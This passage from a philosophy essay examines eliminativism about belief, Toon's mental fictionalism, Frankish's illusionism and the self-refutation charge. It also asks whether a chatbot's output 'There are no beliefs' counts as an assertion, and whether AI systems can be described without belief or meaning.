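He could answer that imagining, like believing, is a real pattern of behaviour. But then his theory would not explain talk about imagination, because to say what it is for Ann to imagine a beach, he would have to say that we imagine a picture of a beach inside her, which uses imagining to explain imagining. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised a similar problem for Daniel Dennett, who holds that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that others can interpret by ascribing beliefs. They asked where Ike's attitude gets its content if the content of Mike's attitude depends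 on how Ike interprets him.

Toon rejects step 2. He thinks that pretence is a public activity with rules, like putting on a play, and that people can take part in it without imagining anything. Near the end of a long tour, an actor playing the inspector in J. B. Priestley's *An Inspector Calls* may spend his time on stage thinking about picking up his children from school, but he is still pretending to be the inspector.

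This example shows that someone can pretend without imagining anything at the time, but not that pretending requires no thoughts at all. Suppose a confused man wanders onto the stage, takes the set for a real house and happens to say and do just what the actor would have done. He is not pretending, apparently because he doesn't realise that he is in a play. Toon can reply that the difference will show up in what the two men do at other times. When the inspector reports that a young woman has died, the confused man may try to telephone her family, and the actor will go home after the curtain falls. If realising that one is in a play is a pattern of behaviour, Toon can describe the difference without mentioning anything inside either man's head.

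The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that an account of social behaviour could capture everything about pretence, or distinguish people who talk metaphorically about inner states from people who mean it literally. It also finds little sign that ordinary people are pretending. A defence lawyer would get nowhere by arguing that her client could not have acted on the alleged beliefs because beliefs are unreal. I think Toon can answer the lawyer. On his view, the prosecutor is making a literal claim about how the defendant behaved, and the lawyer's argument is no better than weighing George to find out whether he has a burden. The more general objection, that people don't seem to be pretending, is harder to answer. People who say that prices have risen will readily agree that nothing has moved upwards, but they are less ready to agree that nobody has anything in mind.

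Toon also has to explain why he accepts representations on paper but rejects those in the head. He argues that the idea of an inner representation is incoherent, because our ordinary concept of a representation applies to things such as maps and sentences, which represent by social convention, and there are no social conventions inside the head. This argument is probably inadequate as it stands. People first used the word "wave" for something that happens in water, but physicists still made sense when they called light a wave. Toon allows that scientists may one day develop a coherent technical notion of inner representation, though he doubts that such representations would count as beliefs.

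In 2025 the journal *Philosophical Psychology* published several discussions of Toon's book. Gough (2025), in *Mental fictionalism and the dangers of Cartesian apologia*, disputes Toon's claim that we cannot avoid talking about the mind as an inner world. The *Iliad* is full of emotions, desires and decisions, but Homer assigns them to various parts of a person, and even hands and feet can be eager to fight. Aristotle grouped thinking with digestion and growth. Gough considers the metaphor of an inner world harmful as well as avoidable, partly because of how it makes us think about psychiatric illness. He grants that his criticism does not directly challenge Toon's account of particular states such as belief. But the Homeric evidence does suggest that people could say what Achilles wanted long before they had the picture that Toon thinks they were projecting. Toon may be able to accept this,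 since he proposes separate metaphors for memory, desire and reasoning.

*Folk psychology as collective imagination* (2025) offers a friendlier revision, treating the make-believe as a shared practice of imagination that can persist in people's habits and in the objects around them. This fits the case of the bored actor, but it brings back the word "imagination", which Toon had avoided. Someone must now explain how a group can imagine something if none of its members has any thoughts.

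### Who can finish the sentence

| | Denies | Says instead of "I believe this theory, and it is true" | Has yet to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churchland | All propositional attitudes | A report of a brain state, or approval of an übersatz that has some virtue | What the virtue is, and what makes one brain state better than another |
| Rosenberg | That anything has content | A signal shaped by selection and learning, with the claim that the theory is eurt | What eurt is, if it is not truth |
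| Hutto and Myin | Content in basic cognition | The same sentence, taken literally | How language users acquire content, and how animals plan without it |
| Toon | Representations inside the head | "I behave as if I had this theory written down inside me, and it is true" | What makes behaviour pretence, and how public sentences get their meaning |

Hutto, Myin and Toon can finish the sentence because they accept that public language has content. They therefore need an explanation of meaning that does not rely on the thoughts of language users. Toon sketches one, adapted from John Haugeland. It starts with creatures that tend to act alike, reward those who conform and punish those who don't. Their tools acquire correct uses, as a screwdriver is for turning screws. Some of their sounds also acquire correct uses, such as naming things, and meaning is roughly this correct use. Toon allows these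 creatures the simple beliefs and intentions that we ascribe to dogs, which an eliminativist cannot do. But the animals in the signalling game established a convention without beliefs or intentions, so an eliminativist might combine the two accounts.

She could then say that "There are no beliefs" is meaningful and true, although nobody believes it. She would have to admit that sentences have content, which Rosenberg will not do. Boghossian's warning that doubts about thoughts spread to words would apply to her only if her case against beliefs rested on doubts about content, and Churchland's main complaints did not rest on such doubts. This looks like the best position for someone who still wants to deny that anyone has ever believed anything. But nobody has yet worked it out in detail, and a call that correlates with the presence of hawks is much simpler than a sentence that denies that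 something exists.

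## Frankish's illusionism: whether an illusion of experience is itself an experience

An eliminativist about belief struggles to say what she is doing when she states her theory. Keith Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, avoids this problem because he accepts that people make judgments, some of them false. He denies only that experiences have the felt qualities they seem to have, such as the hurtfulness of a pain or the look of green. His critics reply that these qualities cannot merely seem to exist, because seeming is already a kind of experience.

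### What the illusionist denies

When you look at a lawn, light reaches your eyes, your brain distinguishes the grass from the path, and you become able to say that the grass is green. Most philosophers think there is also something it is like for you to see the grass, which someone blind from birth could not learn from a textbook on vision. They call states with this felt aspect phenomenally conscious, and their felt qualities phenomenal properties. The quality that goes with seeing green is sometimes called "greenish", since the lawn, not the experience, is green.

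It is hard to see how a brain could have phenomenal properties. Frankish compares our options to those we would have if somebody appeared to move objects by thought alone. We could accept that the power is real and revise physics, accept it and look for a known force that explains it, or conclude that it is a trick and find out how it works. Frankish recommends the third approach to phenomenal properties. In his view, introspection (our way of telling what is going on in our own minds) represents our experiences as having these properties, but nothing has them. He calls the task of explaining why we are so sure that we have them the illusion problem.

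Frankish accepts that something happens when you see green. Your brain is in a state with some complicated physical property, which causes introspection to represent your experience as greenish. He calls a physical property that typically has this effect quasi-phenomenal. The one involved in seeing green might include the activity of certain visual cells, associations with leaves and a slight calming effect. Introspection leaves out this detail and presents a single, simple quality. Nicholas Humphrey compares this to a real, ungainly object that looks, from exactly the right angle, like a solid triangle of a kind that could not exist in three dimensions.

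Many materialists prefer to say that phenomenal properties are real physical properties, and that introspection is wrong only in making them seem private or impossible to describe. Frankish calls this weak illusionism and doubts that it is stable. He asks what is left of a phenomenal property once we take away the privacy, the indescribability and so on, apart from a physical property that makes us believe in a phenomenal one. Weak illusionism is a form of reductive materialism, whereas Frankish's own view eliminates phenomenal properties. But he avoids the word "eliminativism", partly because it suggests that he rejects folk psychology as a whole.

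One of Frankish's arguments concerns zombies, imaginary beings physically just like us but without phenomenal properties. If phenomenal properties are not physical, a zombie would insist that it had them as firmly as we do, because its brain would move its mouth in the same way. So the fact that we insist we have them is no evidence that we do. Frankish also argues that when something resists physical explanation and we can detect it from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is usually that it is an illusion.

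### The charge of self-defeat

The objection runs as follows.

1. According to illusionism, nobody has phenomenally conscious experiences, but it seems to people that they do.
2. If something seems to be so to someone, she is having a phenomenally conscious experience.
3. So if illusionism is true, people have phenomenally conscious experiences.
4. So if illusionism is true, it is false.

This argument does not depend on anyone asserting illusionism, because the claim that things seem a certain way to people is part of the theory. If the argument's second step is right, illusionism contradicts itself, as mental fictionalism does if pretending requires thoughts.

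An illusionist could avoid the contradiction by giving up the claim that experiences even seem to have phenomenal properties. Mandik (2016) comes close to this in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*. He thinks the technical terms in this debate mean too little for the question to be worth pursuing, and that few people outside philosophy departments find anything strange when they introspect. But philosophers do, and so do many other people after a little reflection, and an illusionist would like to explain why.

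John Searle defended the second step in a 1995 exchange with Daniel Dennett in The New York Review of Books. He had asked his readers to pinch their forearms and notice the pain. Searle argued that we cannot separate how things seem from how they are when the question is whether conscious states exist, as we can when a straight stick looks bent in water, because with consciousness the appearance is the reality. "If it consciously seems to me that I am conscious, then I am conscious," he wrote, and he called Dennett's view self-refuting.

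Galen Strawson gave a similar argument in *The Consciousness Deniers* (2018), where he called the denial of conscious experience the silliest claim ever made. He argues that if a hypnotist makes you feel intense pain, the pain is real even though you have no injury, because "to seem to feel pain is to be in pain". He concludes that any illusion of conscious experience is itself a conscious experience. In *The Realist Dilemma*, Beghetto calls the underlying thesis No-Gap and argues that illusionists can oppose it.

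### Two senses of "seems"

Frankish replies that "It seems to me that I am having a greenish experience" can mean two things. It can mean that I am in a state that feels just like a greenish experience, in which case the seeming is itself an experience. But it can also mean that introspection represents me as having a greenish experience, and representations can be false.

The objection relies on both senses of "seeming". Its first step describes illusionism correctly only if seeming is a matter of representation, since no illusionist says that people are in felt states of seeming. Its second step is true if seeming is a felt state, but not obvious if seeming is a matter of representation. Searle's sentence sounds undeniable because the word "consciously" leads us to read the seeming as felt. Without that word, the claim is that if it seems to me that I am conscious, then I am, which illusionists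 dispute.

Some seemings are clearly not feelings. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which has a prize behind it. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it and offers to let her switch to the remaining door. It seems to most people that switching makes no difference, although it raises her chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. We can explain this seeming as a strong inclination to judge that the chances are equal, which many people still have after seeing the proof.

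A critic may accept this and say that a pain is nothing like a mistake about probability. Perhaps introspection could give us the impression of a greenish quality only by using something that itself felt greenish. But representations don't generally need the properties they represent. The word "green" represents green even in black ink. In *Phenomenal Consciousness*, an exchange with Clark, Frankish uses the example of a printed spiral that seems to turn, although nothing is turning on the page or in the brain. This doesn't prove that feelings work the same way, but it means the critic needs a further reason to think they don't.

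Illusionists can agree with Strawson that to seem to feel pain is to be in pain. Frankish accepts that people are in pain, and so are in states they dislike, attend to and try to end. He denies only that these states also have a phenomenal property. Strawson had written that if Dennett was right, nobody had ever really suffered. Dennett's reply, in a letter, was much the same as Frankish's view: consciousness of course exists, but is not what most people think it is.

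Strawson was not reassured, since Dennett had also written that we are all zombies. In *A hundred years of consciousness* (2019), Strawson complains that such philosophers "looking-glass" the word "consciousness", using it in a sense that leaves out what everyone else means by it. This is a reasonable complaint about presentation, because a reader who is told that consciousness exists may not realise how much the writer has left out. But it does not show that the theory contradicts itself, and Frankish is explicit about what he denies. *Frankish's Illusionism*, a Closer To Truth summary of his position that he approved in September 2025, states that conscious experiences are real and that their phenomenal properties are represented but not instantiated, so nothing has them.

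### Whether having an experience is knowing it

Strawson thinks introspection is different. We know about spirals and game shows by representing them, but he holds that we know our experiences without representing them, because with experience "the having is the knowing". Philosophers call this direct knowledge acquaintance. According to *Not Disillusioned* (Frankish 2016), Martine Nida-Rümelin argues that if having a felt quality and being aware of it are the same thing, then nobody can be aware of a quality she does not have.

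Shenker (2020), in *Denialism*, observes that Strawson's point about pain is about knowledge, not about what exists. But if people cannot be wrong when they report phenomenal properties, then those properties exist. So the charge depends on whether introspection could be wrong about them, and we cannot settle that by considering the word "illusion" alone.

Introspection is wrong about some things. If an experimenter repeatedly changes a colour in a picture and hides each change with a brief interruption, people often fail to notice, even though they would have said they could see the picture perfectly well. Dennett asks someone who believes in phenomenal properties whether the felt colour changed before she noticed. If it did, she had a quality without knowing it. If it did not, the quality seems to depend on her judgment, as illusionists say. This is a problem for the claim that having an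 experience is the same as knowing it. But someone can be wrong about how many coins are in her pocket and still be right that there are some. Strawson could likewise accept that he is not certain which qualities he has, while remaining certain that he has some.

Frankish argues that even this certainty would be of little use. To think or say that I have phenomenal properties, I have to represent them, and any process of representing can go wrong. Acquaintance may be infallible, but it cannot make the critic's assertion, "I have phenomenal properties", infallible. Shabasson (2024), in *Having Experience and Knowing Experience*, notes that most philosophers already distinguish an experience from the subject's knowledge of what it is like. On that view, we can at least ask whether something that seems to be such knowledge could occur without the experience.

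This shows that illusionism is consistent, but not that acquaintance is impossible. Frankish thinks no physical system could be directly acquainted with its own properties. Strawson is also a materialist, but he thinks that experience is wholly physical and that physics describes only the structure of matter, so nothing in physics rules experience out. He would reject the zombie argument, since he thinks anything physically identical to us would also have experiences.

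Strawson probably has a better argument than self-refutation. He compares the theory that consciousness is just behaviour with the theory that it is just pizza. He admits that we formally beg the question if we reject either theory by saying that we know what experience is like, but he thinks this is sometimes the right response. This resembles Lycan's defence of Granny's desire for a beer. One might say that we are far more certain that pain has a felt quality than that every property that resists physical explanation is an illusion. An illusionist has to explain why we would be just as certain if we were wrong.

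### Why the illusion is so hard to shake

François Kammerer has proposed part of an explanation. He points out that we find it easy to suppose that a stick only looks bent, but can hardly make sense of the idea that we only seem to be conscious. According to Frankish's summary, Kammerer traces this to an innate theory of the mind that shapes introspection. On this theory, the world appears to us through experiences, and a deceptive experience of a thing affects us just as an accurate one would, except that the thing is absent. If we try to apply this to experience itself, we get a contradiction:

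1. Suppose I have a deceptive experience of being in pain.
2. Then I am affected just as I would be by an accurate experience of being in pain, but I am not in pain.
3. An accurate experience of being in pain occurs only when I am in pain, and being in pain is part of how it affects me.
4. So I am in pain and I am not in pain.

If Kammerer is right, illusionism will sound absurd whether or not it is true, because our ordinary idea of an illusion does not allow for an illusion of experience. To state the theory, we need a technical idea of illusion, such as a false representation that the mind regularly produces and that persists even after we learn it is false.

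This is a plausible diagnosis of why Searle and Strawson find the matter so obvious. It weakens the argument from absurdity, which was meant to let critics reject illusionism without examining it in detail. But it gives us no reason to accept illusionism, because an innate theory may be true, and Strawson can reply that we find illusionism absurd because it is absurd. People can still be persuaded of a theory that seems absurd to them. The blogger jacktlab, in *Why I am not (yet) an illusionist*, calls self-defeat the knee-jerk objection, and in a June 2026 update reports having held about 60 per cent credence in illusionism for some months.

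### What the illusionist still needs

An illusionist can say "I believe this theory, and it is true" and mean it literally, because she still accepts that people have beliefs, make judgments and represent things, and assertion does not obviously require phenomenal experience. Broad's objection that an illusion involves a misjudgment does not count against her view, since she agrees that people misjudge their experiences.

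Illusionists also have an answer to the complaint that materialists use experience as evidence and then deny that it exists. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, accepts illusionism but thinks it undermines materialism, because people arrived at the physical picture of the world by trusting experience. This would make materialist illusionism self-undermining, not contradictory. Frankish replies that the illusion affects only some of our judgments. Someone who sees a postbox can be right that it is red, because her visual system responds reliably to its surface, but wrong that her experience has a reddish feel. A scientist reading a thermometer needs only the first kind of judgment.

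The illusionist's real difficulty is explaining how introspection could represent a quality that nothing has. Suppose that a mental state is about whatever normally causes it, as many naturalists say in reply to Plantinga. A physical property of the brain normally causes introspection to report a greenish quality, so the report would be about that property, and it would be true. Jesse Prinz similarly argues that if we learn words for experiences by pointing to examples, those words refer to whatever physical states the examples share, and illusionism becomes reductive materialism.

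Frankish therefore prefers a theory on which the content of such a concept depends on its role in our thinking. He suggests that the concept of greenishness might mean "this kind of phenomenal property". "This kind" picks out a real state of the brain, but "phenomenal property" wrongly describes that state as simple and immediately known. A believer at a séance who points at some muslin and says "that kind of ectoplasm" makes a similar mistake.

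Katalin Balog objects that the concept of a felt quality does not seem to be built from other concepts. We can form the idea of a unicorn by combining the ideas of a horse and a horn, but the idea of how pain feels has no obvious parts. Frankish suspects it has hidden ones. Some people with pain asymbolia recognise their pains but do not mind them, which suggests that the ordinary concept of pain includes an element of dislike. This is some evidence that the concept has parts, though dislike is not the part that most needs explaining. Frankish admits his account is still only a sketch.

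An illusionist cannot also accept Rosenberg's view that nothing has content. If nothing has content, introspection does not represent anyone as having a greenish experience, and there is no illusion of Frankish's kind to explain.

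## A language model that writes "there are no beliefs": whether assertion needs a believer

Until recently, a critic who read a well-argued case against beliefs could assume that a person had written it, and could claim that this person had at least one belief. A chatbot can now output such a case. Suppose Ann asks a chatbot whether there are any beliefs, and it outputs a page of text. According to the page, folk psychology explains little about sleep or learning, has hardly changed since Sophocles and fits badly with neuroscience. The last sentence is "There are no beliefs". By coincidence Ruth, a human eliminativist, has published the same page word for word. (It matters that Ann asked a question. If she had requested the best case for one side, the page would be like a speech by a student whose teacher had assigned her that side in a debate, and nobody thinks such a student asserts what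 she says.)

The following three statements cannot all be true:

- Whoever asserts anything has beliefs.
- The chatbot has no beliefs.
- The chatbot has asserted that there are no beliefs.

The critic's linking premise is that only something with beliefs can assert anything. If that is right, either the chatbot has beliefs or nothing was asserted. If it has beliefs, eliminativism is false and the chatbot is a counterexample to its own output, as Ruth is according to her critics. If nothing was asserted, the page has no more of an author than a parrot's sentence does.

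An eliminativist would like to keep the second and third statements and reject the first. She would then have an example of assertion without belief that even some of her critics might accept, because many people who are sure that Ruth has beliefs are equally sure that chatbots have none. But she would have to show that the chatbot asserted something.

### The function and the system around it

Strictly speaking, a large language model is a mathematical function. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) distinguishes this bare model from the larger system that engineers build around it. Given the words "It follows that there are no", the bare model might assign a probability of 0.6 to "beliefs", 0.1 to "such" and much less to thousands of other tokens. To produce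 a page of text, a program repeatedly picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the function again. When Ann sends another message, a second loop adds it to the input.

It is hard to count the bare model as asserting anything, because it assigns some probability to "There are no beliefs" and some to "There are beliefs", and a separate program picks one. Shanahan thinks it is a category mistake to confuse knowing which words usually follow others with knowing facts about the world. Someone may know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

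The whole chatbot is a better candidate because it at least does something. In 2022 Shanahan denied that a simple chatbot had beliefs, properly speaking, and some readers took him to mean that no system built on a language model ever could. He rejected this interpretation in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). A person who is asked whether a nearby pot is full of water can go and look, and answer according to what she finds, but a chatbot that only exchanges text can't. Shanahan thinks we need less caution in using the word "belief" as engineers add cameras, web searches, the ability to run programs and perhaps a robot's body.

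Many chatbots now have some of these additions, but they make little difference to Ann's page, because nobody can settle whether there are beliefs by looking. Ruth's experience of looking into pots hardly puts her in a better position than the chatbot to answer this question.

### Expressing a belief

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Assertion*, Gottlob Frege held that an assertion is the outward sign of a judgment. To judge is to go from considering a thought to accepting it as true. Someone who says "If there are no beliefs, nobody has ever lied" utters the words "there are no beliefs" without asserting that there are none.

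The simplest account of this kind is that to assert something is to express one's belief in it. To allow for liars, Williams and Bayne (2024) suggest in *Chatting with Bots* that an asserter must at least be capable of believing or disbelieving what she says. If so, the linking premise is nearly true by definition, and if eliminativism is true, neither Ruth nor the chatbot has asserted anything. But an eliminativist will reject this account along with the rest of folk psychology.

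### Being subject to a rule

Timothy Williamson proposed in 2000 that a rule defines assertion, much as rules define a game. The rule is that one must assert only what one knows. PhilPapers' *Norms of Assertion* lists rival rules, such as one that requires justified belief and one that requires only truth.

On the usual view that knowledge involves belief, Ruth knows nothing if there are no beliefs, and she breaks Williamson's rule whenever she asserts anything. But she is still making assertions. A footballer who handles the ball breaks a rule, and he can break it only because he is playing. Williamson's rule therefore supports only the charge that her theory is self-undermining. Even this charge fails if the rule is to assert only what is true, because if there are no beliefs, Ruth's assertion that there are none is true.

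The rule may not apply to a chatbot at all, just as a dog that runs onto the pitch and picks up the ball has not committed a foul. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) propose two requirements for being able to assert. An asserter's outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, because its outputs are supposed only to be probable. A model trained further to give correct answers may meet the first requirement, but Butlin and Viebahn think it still fails the second.

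As Williams and Bayne explain, Butlin and Viebahn set three conditions for sanctioning a speaker. Listeners must keep track of its credibility, it must be sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the third condition with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It meets the first two conditions, but nobody has punished it, because nothing is bad for a thermometer. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system probably has interests only if it is conscious or cares about something, and they see little reason to think that either is true of current chatbots.

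Neither of their requirements mentions belief, so Ruth could perhaps meet both without having beliefs. Her reviewers can embarrass her, and she will be more careful next time. She has to explain how embarrassment can be bad for someone who has no desires. But embarrassment is unpleasant, and someone who denies only beliefs and desires can accept that there are unpleasant feelings.

### Taking on a commitment

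Robert Brandom's account of assertion, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), looks more promising for the eliminativist. He holds that to assert something is to commit oneself publicly to it and take responsibility for giving reasons if asked. Other people keep a kind of score of what each speaker has committed herself to and what she is entitled to claim. If Ruth admits on Monday that folk psychology has developed, her colleagues will object when she denies it on Tuesday.

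None of this obviously requires a belief. But Brandom uses "doxastic commitment" where other philosophers would say "belief", and a critic may say that these commitments are beliefs under another name. Ruth must also explain how her colleagues can keep score without beliefs about what she said.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that language models fit Brandom's inferentialism, which explains a sentence's meaning by its role in inference instead of by what it stands for. For instance, we go directly from "This is an apple" to "This is a fruit" without adding the premise that all apples are fruits. Brandom, following Wilfrid Sellars, calls this a material inference. Arai and Tsugawa point out that models pick up such inferences from patterns in text, although nobody has programmed the rules of logic into them. Brandom also explains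 meaning by public norms before he mentions mental content. They count this as an advantage because we can apply his theory to a model without first deciding whether it has a mind. They admit significant tensions between the theory and the way models process text.

At most, this shows that the sentences on Ann's page stand in the right inferential relations to one another, not that the chatbot has committed itself to any of them. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) uses Brandom to reach the opposite conclusion. He says that a chatbot's outputs enter into our scorekeeping, but that the chatbot undertakes no commitments, because it would first have to be in a position where others could challenge it, sanction it and make it bear the consequences. In his view, no behavioral evidence could show that a system is in such a position.

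Williams and Bayne attach more importance to behaviour. They note that advanced chatbots, to an impressive degree, defend and explain their outputs, avoid contradicting them and withdraw those shown to be wrong. But suppose Ann raises a good objection and the chatbot outputs a retraction. Ten minutes later it may give another user the original page, and nobody will accuse it of going back on its word. Within a single conversation there is a kind of score of what the chatbot has claimed and withdrawn, but hardly any of it carries over to the next. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) makes a related complaint about model text that claims more than the evidence supports. Readers then use the claim as a premise, and nobody has to answer for it.

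A company could build a chatbot that remembered all its conversations, and people might start to hold it to what it had said. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine the standing it now lacks. If they could, that standing would depend more on how we treat the machine than on what is inside it, which fits eliminativism well.

The table applies these accounts to the chatbot as it is now and to Ruth on the supposition that her theory is true.

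| What asserting requires | Has the chatbot asserted anything? | Has Ruth, if there are no beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing a belief, or at least being capable of belief | Not if there are no beliefs; otherwise only if it is capable of belief | No |
| Being subject to the rule "assert only what you know" | Only if the rule applies to it, which is doubtful | Yes, but she breaks the rule |
| Producing outputs with a descriptive function and being open to sanctions | No, because losing credibility is not bad for it | Probably, if losing credibility can be bad for someone without desires |
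| Undertaking a commitment to give reasons | Doubtful, because it outputs reasons but nobody holds it to them | Yes, if other people can keep score without beliefs |

The chatbot does not clearly assert something without having beliefs in any of these rows. The accounts that do not require belief require something else, such as a reputation to lose, which Ruth has and the chatbot lacks. An eliminativist would do better to use herself as an example of assertion without belief, but her critics will then say that she has beliefs.

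### Whether somebody else is speaking

Some philosophers think that a person or a company asserts things through the machine. According to Williams and Bayne, Philip Nickel compared artificial speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but her father is responsible for what she says. Green and Michel's example is a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for whatever the system prints.

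The company that built Ann's chatbot does not stand behind "There are no beliefs" in this way, and it probably never meant to take a position on the matter. On this proposal, the company would also contradict itself if the chatbot gave the next user the opposite answer. The proposal works better for someone who uses a chatbot to write on her own behalf. If Ruth asks it to draft her next paper and publishes the result under her name, she has asserted what the paper says, but we still have to ask whether Ruth has beliefs.

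Fintan Mallory suggests that people who talk to chatbots are engaging in make-believe. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) describes the prompts and outputs as props, like a cardboard box used as a pretend fire engine. Users make believe that the chatbot is an agent with beliefs who can make assertions, though they need not know they are pretending. If this is right, Ann is in the odd position of pretending, as she reads her page, that someone with beliefs has told her that nobody has any.

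Williams and Bayne object that Mallory puts chatbots on a level with pocket calculators. They prefer to call chatbots proto-asserters, and compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. The toddler has only some of the abilities that assertion requires, and those only in part. This seems a sensible description of an intermediate case, but it doesn't help the eliminativist, because Williams and Bayne think belief also comes in degrees. A chatbot that partly asserts that there are no beliefs may also partly believe it.

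### Whether the belief does any work

A computer can announce a departure gate at an airport as well as an employee can. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why the employee's announcement should count as an assertion and the computer's should not, when passengers learn the gate in the same way from both. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) denies that current language models can assert anything. But he allows that someone could call the computer's announcement a "quasi-assertion" and say that the speaker's belief makes no difference to how listeners acquire knowledge, as long as some reliable state of information caused the words. An eliminativist could say that humans have only ever made quasi-assertions.

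Almotahari replies that when people successfully pass on knowledge by giving their word, the speaker considers the listener's goal when deciding what to say, which he calls discursive respect. He argues that in a joint activity that depends on cooperation, we owe respect to anyone who respects us. Since we do not owe respect to current language models, he concludes that they do not respect us and so cannot assert.

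One could reverse the argument and say that if a chatbot did take Ann's goals into account, that would be a reason to think it owed her something. Almotahari also admits that he is partly deciding how to use the word "assertion". His account is no better for Ruth, since deciding what to say based on someone else's goals seems to involve beliefs about those goals.

Passengers take the gate number in an airport announcement on trust, but nobody should accept eliminativism because Ruth or a chatbot has vouched for it. Ann has to follow the arguments on the page and decide whether they are good. She could do this equally well if she had found the page in a bottle on a beach, provided she could read it.

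*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* would challenge that proviso. It argues that an output has no meaning of its own unless the right intentions lie behind it, and that language models lack them. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, anotherpanacea replies to reasoning of this kind that a description of neurons firing doesn't mention intentions either, yet people have them. An eliminativist will accept the comparison and conclude that people have no intentions either. To avoid making her own writing meaningless, she must deny that meaning depends on intentions, as Churchland did. She can say that the conventions of English give "There are no beliefs" its meaning, whoever or whatever produces it.

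If she is right about that, Ann's page contains a theory and the chatbot may have no beliefs. But a library book can also contain a theory without having beliefs. This doesn't trouble critics of eliminativism, because their claim was about the people who write books and defend what is in them. To hold a theory, and not merely store or print one, the chatbot would have to use what it had output, for example by explaining people's behaviour differently from then on. But if Ann asks it why Maria took an umbrella, it will very likely output that Maria believed it was raining. Ruth talks this way too, but only until neuroscientists give her something better. When the chatbot does it, Ann usually has to notice the conflict with "there are no beliefs" and decide whether it matters.

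Fenoglio holds that the standing of any output depends entirely on how people interpret and use it. This may be too general, because one program can write a formal proof and another can check it and use the result without anyone being involved. But it seems right about Ann's page. She turns the text into a theory by reading it, comparing it with other theories and asking whether it is true.

### Where the arguments came from

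Language models are trained on vast amounts of human writing, including much philosophy about belief and assertion. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *Assertion and Belief* how much difference this can make. They tested twelve models on Moore's paradox, using 200 statements such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". They told each model that Robin had sincerely made one of these statements, and asked whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models, like people, accepted such statements less often than ordinary sentences but more often than outright contradictions.

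In another version, Robin was reading the first half of the sentence aloud from a worksheet and adding her own comment. The models accepted the sentence more often in this version, by an average of 53 percentage points when they output some reasoning first and 40 when they did not. The same change of setting raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. The models appear to distinguish between asserting something and merely saying the words.

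But when Robin had good evidence that the gate was closed and nevertheless believed that it was open, the models answered that she would say only that it was open. Yet when they had to work out Robin's state of mind from "The gate is closed, but I don't believe that", they answered that she might be in that same state. Some of the models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. Their questions were about Robin, so the results do not show whether a chatbot can itself assert anything. But they suggest that a chatbot's output about belief and assertion is weak evidence about either, because it may largely repeat what philosophers have said.

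This limits what anyone can conclude from Ann's page. If people have beliefs, then beliefs helped produce the model's training text, and the page is partly an indirect result of what Churchland believed. It therefore doesn't show that a case against beliefs could have existed in a world without believers. If people have no beliefs, then Churchland had already made the case without having any beliefs in 1981, and the chatbot's page adds nothing to that example.

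A better example would be a system that learned to communicate without any human text, like the animals in the signalling game, and then produced arguments about its own workings. As far as I know, nobody has built one. If somebody did, we would have to translate its signals to know what it was arguing for, and translators usually start by assuming that speakers believe most of what they say.

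## Describing AI systems without belief, goal and meaning

An engineer who says only that language models have no beliefs doesn't have Ruth's problem of explaining how she can state a theory on which nobody believes anything. The engineer's claim is limited to language models, as a botanist's claim that plants have no beliefs is limited to plants, so she can still have beliefs herself. Only a language model could refute the claim by asserting it, and it is doubtful whether any language model asserts things.

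She can just as consistently deny that models have goals or meanings. She can use meaningful English words to say that nothing inside a model means anything. The self-refutation argument limits only what she can deny about herself, so we can't use it to determine whether a model has beliefs. We need evidence about models for that, and some idea of how well we could describe them without the word "belief".

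### Reasons that apply to the engineer too

The engineer's elimination stays local only if her reasons apply to machines and not to people. Suppose she says that a model has no beliefs because it only multiplies matrices. Someone could reply that her brain only passes signals between cells. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines arguments like hers, which appeal to how a model works or how engineers trained it. According to the paper, such an argument shows that beliefs are superfluous only if the mechanical explanation competes with the one that mentions beliefs and is better. Most people think we can explain why Maria took her umbrella both by her beliefs and by her neurons. The engineer must therefore say why the two kinds of explanation exclude each other in machines but not in people. If she says they exclude each other in people too, her elimination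 becomes global and she has to answer Baker.

Saying that a model just predicts the next token doesn't help. When it completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", it predicts a token, and it may also be drawing a conclusion. Grzankowski and colleagues add that the remark about tokens predicts very little. In a test that psychologists give to children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. If a model answers correctly because it keeps track of what Sally has seen, it should also pass when we change the story, but if it has only matched a familiar pattern, it may well fail. Both hypotheses are consistent with its predicting the next token, so we can't tell from that description which result to expect.

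They allow that facts about training sometimes compete with a mental explanation. A model trained on people's descriptions of their feelings would probably produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. This argument is weaker for belief. The training text is also full of sentences that begin "I believe", but we use beliefs to explain much more than the sentences in which people mention them.

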